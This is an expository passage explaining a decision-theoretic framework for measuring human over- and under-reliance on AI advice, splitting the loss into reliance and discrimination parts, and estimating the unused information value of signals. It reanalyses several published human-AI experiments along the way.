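The *rational baseline*, $R_\varnothing$, is the score from always following the same party, whichever is better on average. The *rational benchmark*, $R$, is the score of a decision-maker who chooses afresh in each case. This decision-maker sees a signal $v$, made up of the case itself and both recommendations, and knows how often each party is right given that signal:

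$$R=E_v\Big[\max\big(E[\text{user's score}\mid v],\;E[\text{AI's score}\mid v]\big)\Big]$$

The difference $\Delta=R-R_\varnothing$ is the most anyone could gain by choosing between the recommendations case by case. The appropriate level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which the rational decision-maker sides with the AI. People who side with the AI more often over-rely on it, and people who do so less often under-rely.

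The third score, $R^m$, is what a rational decision-maker would achieve if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real user did but could choose the cases. They rank the disagreements by how much better they expect the AI to do than the user, then follow the AI from the top of the list until they reach the user's reliance level. The fourth, $B$, is the user's actual score.

Suppose the AI in the yes/no task also states high or low confidence. On the 38 disagreements, the (invented) results are

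| AI's confidence | Cases | AI right | User right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Low | 16 | 4 | 12 |

Always following the AI gives a baseline of 0.80. The rational decision-maker follows the AI only when the AI's confidence is high. This decision-maker gets 32 of the disagreements right, as well as the 56 cases where both parties were right, which gives a benchmark of 0.88. The appropriate reliance level is 22/38, or 58%.

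Suppose a real user follows the AI on 24 disagreements, a reliance level of 63%. A rational decision-maker who had to keep to that level would follow it on all 22 high-confidence cases and two low-confidence ones. Each of those two lowers the expected number of right answers by 0.5, since the AI is right on a quarter of such cases and the user on three quarters. The constrained benchmark is therefore 0.87. The real user scores 0.82 because they follow the AI on only 18 high-confidence cases and on six low-confidence ones.

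### Splitting the loss

The user's shortfall from the benchmark is $R-B$. Adding and subtracting $R^m$ splits it in two, and dividing by $\Delta$ expresses each part as a share of the available gain:

$$\frac{R-B}{\Delta}=\underbrace{\frac{R-R^m}{\Delta}}_{\text{reliance loss}}+\underbrace{\frac{R^m-B}{\Delta}}_{\text{discrimination loss}}$$

In the example, the available gain is 0.08. The reliance loss, from following the AI too often, is 0.01/0.08, or 12.5%. The discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong cases, is 0.05/0.08, or 62.5%. The remaining 25% is the user's gain over the baseline.

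The right reliance level does not guarantee a good score. A user who followed the AI on 22 of the disagreements, chosen at random, would have no reliance loss but would score only about 0.76, less than by always following the AI. A wrong reliance level also may not reduce the payoff, since every level would give the same payoff if the user and the AI were both guessing. For this reason, Guo and colleagues measure the loss in payoffs rather than in percentages of advice accepted.

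The rational decision-maker still gets 12 cases wrong. Eight of these count as over-reliance and four as under-reliance by the usual definition, though nobody with the same evidence could have done better on average.

The two losses may need different remedies. Publishing the AI's overall accuracy may reduce a reliance loss, but a user with a large discrimination loss needs help telling when to rely on the AI and when not to. That user may be misjudging the AI or themselves, and the framework doesn't distinguish between the two errors. Guo and colleagues also concede that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

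### Three experiments reanalysed

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each group of 80 people received a different amount of help from an AI that was right 87% of the time. People without the AI's help were right 51.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Those who saw the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy were right 74.6% of the time.

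In the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, the rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, which no group reached. People's own answers added so little to the AI's that even perfect use of both would hardly have beaten the AI alone. The experiment could compare displays but was poorly suited to testing for complementarity.

Guo and colleagues also compared the accuracy statement with a display that highlighted influential words. The reliance losses were similar, but the discrimination loss was smaller with the statement. They suggest that the statement helped people recognise which reviews the AI could judge better than they could. It is unclear how, because the statement gave the same 87% for every review. The percentages can also be misleading when the available gain is this small. If the gain were one point, a shortfall of 12 points would be a loss of 1,200%.

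Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made complementarity more likely by selecting cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In every condition, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations did not significantly improve the results further, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which looks like over-reliance.

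Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT questions. People followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Persuading these people to trust the AI a little less would therefore have achieved almost nothing, because they needed a way to tell which answers to doubt. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation provides this only if it lets the user check the answer, as a path drawn through a maze does.

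In the third experiment, which Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton published in 2021, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, giving both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. Guo and colleagues scored both with the quadratic rule and found that the probabilities scored better.

Part of that difference comes from the scoring rule. If a defendant has a 40% chance of re-arrest, a report of 40% earns 0.76 on average, while the better of the two yes/no answers earns 0.60, so even a perfect judge would score higher with probabilities. A fairer comparison is with people's own scores before they had help. With the AI, their probability estimates improved but their yes/no decisions did not. Apparently the better estimates didn't lead to better decisions, which fits the original finding that no fixed threshold connected people's estimates to their decisions.

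The experiment also compared people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction with people who saw it immediately. The original researchers found no clear difference. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss. However, Guo and colleagues describe the opposite reliance result in an appendix, while also writing that all their conclusions held up. It is therefore unclear which group had the smaller reliance loss.

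### Information left unused

The 2024 framework shows how much people lose, but not what they overlooked. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, proposed a way to find out, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, developed further. They reason that any information people use must show up in their decisions. If a signal $V$ still helps to predict the truth once the decisions $D$ are known, people have left some of it unused:

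$$\text{unused value of }V=R(D,V)-R(D)$$

$R(\cdot)$ is the best average payoff a rational decision-maker could get from the information in brackets. The increase in $R$ from adding the signal to people's recorded decisions is the marginal value that Amin and colleagues use in their theory, except that the decisions replace people's private evidence. To estimate it, the researchers train one model to predict the truth from the decisions and the signal, and another to predict it from the decisions alone. They then work out the best choice under each model and compare the average payoffs.

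In the example above, the user's first answers are worth 0.70 alone and 0.88 with the AI's answers and confidence, so the AI's unused value to the user is 0.18. The formula also works in the other direction. The AI alone scores 0.80, so the user's first answers can add 0.08 to its score.

The per-case version makes the same comparison using only cases where the signal took a particular value. In the example, a low-confidence answer from the AI has no unused value because the user should keep their own answer anyway, so all of the 0.18 comes from high-confidence answers.

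Guo and colleagues used the per-case value to design a new kind of explanation. SHAP, a standard method, shows how much each feature of a case raised or lowered the AI's prediction. Their version, ILIV-SHAP, shows how much each feature contributed to the information that people tend to miss. They tested it on 421 people who estimated the prices of 12 houses alone and then again with an AI's prediction. Two of the six features had meaningless names and rescaled values, so people could make little use of them. The first of two AIs used all six features, and the second used only the four understandable ones. Noise added to the first AI's data kept the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first had more unused value (4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0).

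| Reduction in people's average error (percentage points) | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with missed information highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with more unused value | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI with less unused value | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the first AI, people did better with the new explanation than with SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). These p-values are probably too small, because the tests seem to treat each person's 12 estimates as independent. The researchers also conclude that an AI with more unused value helps people more, but the difference across all conditions was not significant (p = 0.555). Without the new explanation, people did slightly better with the AI that had less unused value. Unused value measures what people could gain, but most people may need to be shown where it is before they can use it.

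A reanalysis of 34,783 predictions from four earlier tasks also gives only loose support. The AI's unused value was highest for dating artworks, where people's error fell most. But it was lowest for recognising cities, and people still improved more than twice as much there as on a census task, where the unused value was higher.

Two demonstrations apply the method to recorded decisions. One compared five image classifiers with radiologists' reports as sources of information about heart problems, which blood tests had confirmed or ruled out. Each classifier captured at least 20% of the total available value that the reports had left unused, and each lacked some of the information in the reports. But the analysis reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so the radiologists' text may have contained some of the information that looks unused.

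In the other study, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Their unaided judgments contained about 15% of the total available value, and the AI's predictions about 65%. After people had seen those predictions, their judgments still contained only 30%. A flickering face was the clue in which people had left the most value unused and the AI the least. When the clue was the presence of a person with dark skin, the AI had left more value unused than people had. A designer might not want to encourage anyone to use that feature, even if it was informative in these videos.

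The approach also helps show why explanations often help less than expected. A rational decision-maker who already sees the case and knows how the AI behaves learns nothing from an explanation computed from that same information. In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), the features of a task had a potential value to people of about 0.12, while the explanations alone had little. An explanation can still direct attention to something a real user would miss. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains language models to do this with text, with unused value as the training objective.

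### When the benchmark knows too much

The rational decision-maker needs to know how often each party is right given the signal, and the researcher must estimate this from the experiment. That works well if the signal is just high or low confidence. If the signal includes the full text of a review, almost every signal is unique, so most estimates are based on a single outcome.

Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds. For the upper bound, they treat the recorded outcomes as the true probabilities. If every signal is unique, this benchmark uses hindsight to pick the right party whenever either is right. For the lower bound, they group similar signals and find the best choice for each group, using held-out data to check that the groups are not too small. A true rational decision-maker could group the signals the same way, so apart from sampling error they would do at least as well.

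The choice of bound can change the diagnosis. Suppose every case in the example came with its own unique description.

| | Upper bound | Lower bound (grouped by confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Constrained benchmark | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Reliance loss | 0% | 12.5% |
| Discrimination loss | 86% | 62.5% |
| Gain achieved | 14% | 25% |

Under the upper bound, the constrained benchmark assigns the user's 24 acceptances to the 24 cases where only the AI was right. The reliance loss disappears and bad luck counts as poor discrimination, which is the same fault as in the usual definition. Guo and colleagues used the upper bound for their main results, including the finding that discrimination was the main problem on the LSAT questions. That finding is more credible because they reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with grouped signals.

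Estimates of unused value have a similar weakness. On the X-ray data, three prediction methods gave estimates of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the value of the same images. Guo and colleagues prove that the error is at most twice the prediction model's calibration error, multiplied by the range of payoffs. For the best-calibrated of the three, this bound is about 0.05, or half the estimate. The bound covers only the value that could be gained by reinterpreting the model's outputs. For example, a model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated, but the estimated value of any signal would be zero.

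### What the method asks of an experiment

To apply the framework, researchers need to know what each user answered before seeing the AI's answer. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 collected this initial answer, but records of ordinary work rarely include it. Lai and Tan gave each participant only one level of help, so the "human recommendation" for people who saw the AI's answer has to come from other participants. Those participants' answers can't show what a particular person would have said. Asking everyone to answer first solves this problem, but it may change how they use the advice.

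The user must also choose between their own answer and the AI's. In the house-price task, someone who guesses $160,000 and sees a prediction of $135,000 may settle on a figure in between, which could be more accurate than either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the accept-or-reject set-up to studies of AI that predicts a label. A chatbot's user may keep one paragraph of a reply and rewrite the next, so the researcher has no single choice to score.

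Researchers also have to specify the payoffs, which can determine whether a person has anything to add. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, paired an image classifier with five radiologists on five chest findings. When both kinds of error were equally bad, the cases where a radiologist's reading most improved the classifier's prediction tended to be those where it was most valuable to the decision, for all 25 combinations of radiologist and finding. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, the radiologists knew just as much, but in 18 of the 25 combinations their readings had an estimated value of zero on every case because no reading would have changed the decision.

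A payoff that counts only correct answers can also miss what the user wants. In *Offloading Score* (2026), some people relied heavily on a coding tool and still scored well on questions about the system. Several of them had used the tool for features they didn't know how to build. For a user who wants to learn, the payoff should include what they understand afterwards.

Finally, the rational decision-maker starts with knowledge that a real user has to acquire. In the example, they know before the first case that the user is right on three quarters of the low-confidence disagreements. A newcomer can't know that, and even a perfect Bayesian learner would lose points while finding out. The discrimination loss therefore measures how much better people could do with full knowledge, not how irrational they are. To measure irrationality, researchers would need a second benchmark that starts with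 only the participants' instructions and learns from the same feedback. The gap between the two benchmarks would be the loss due to missing information, and only the rest would count as people misusing the information they had.
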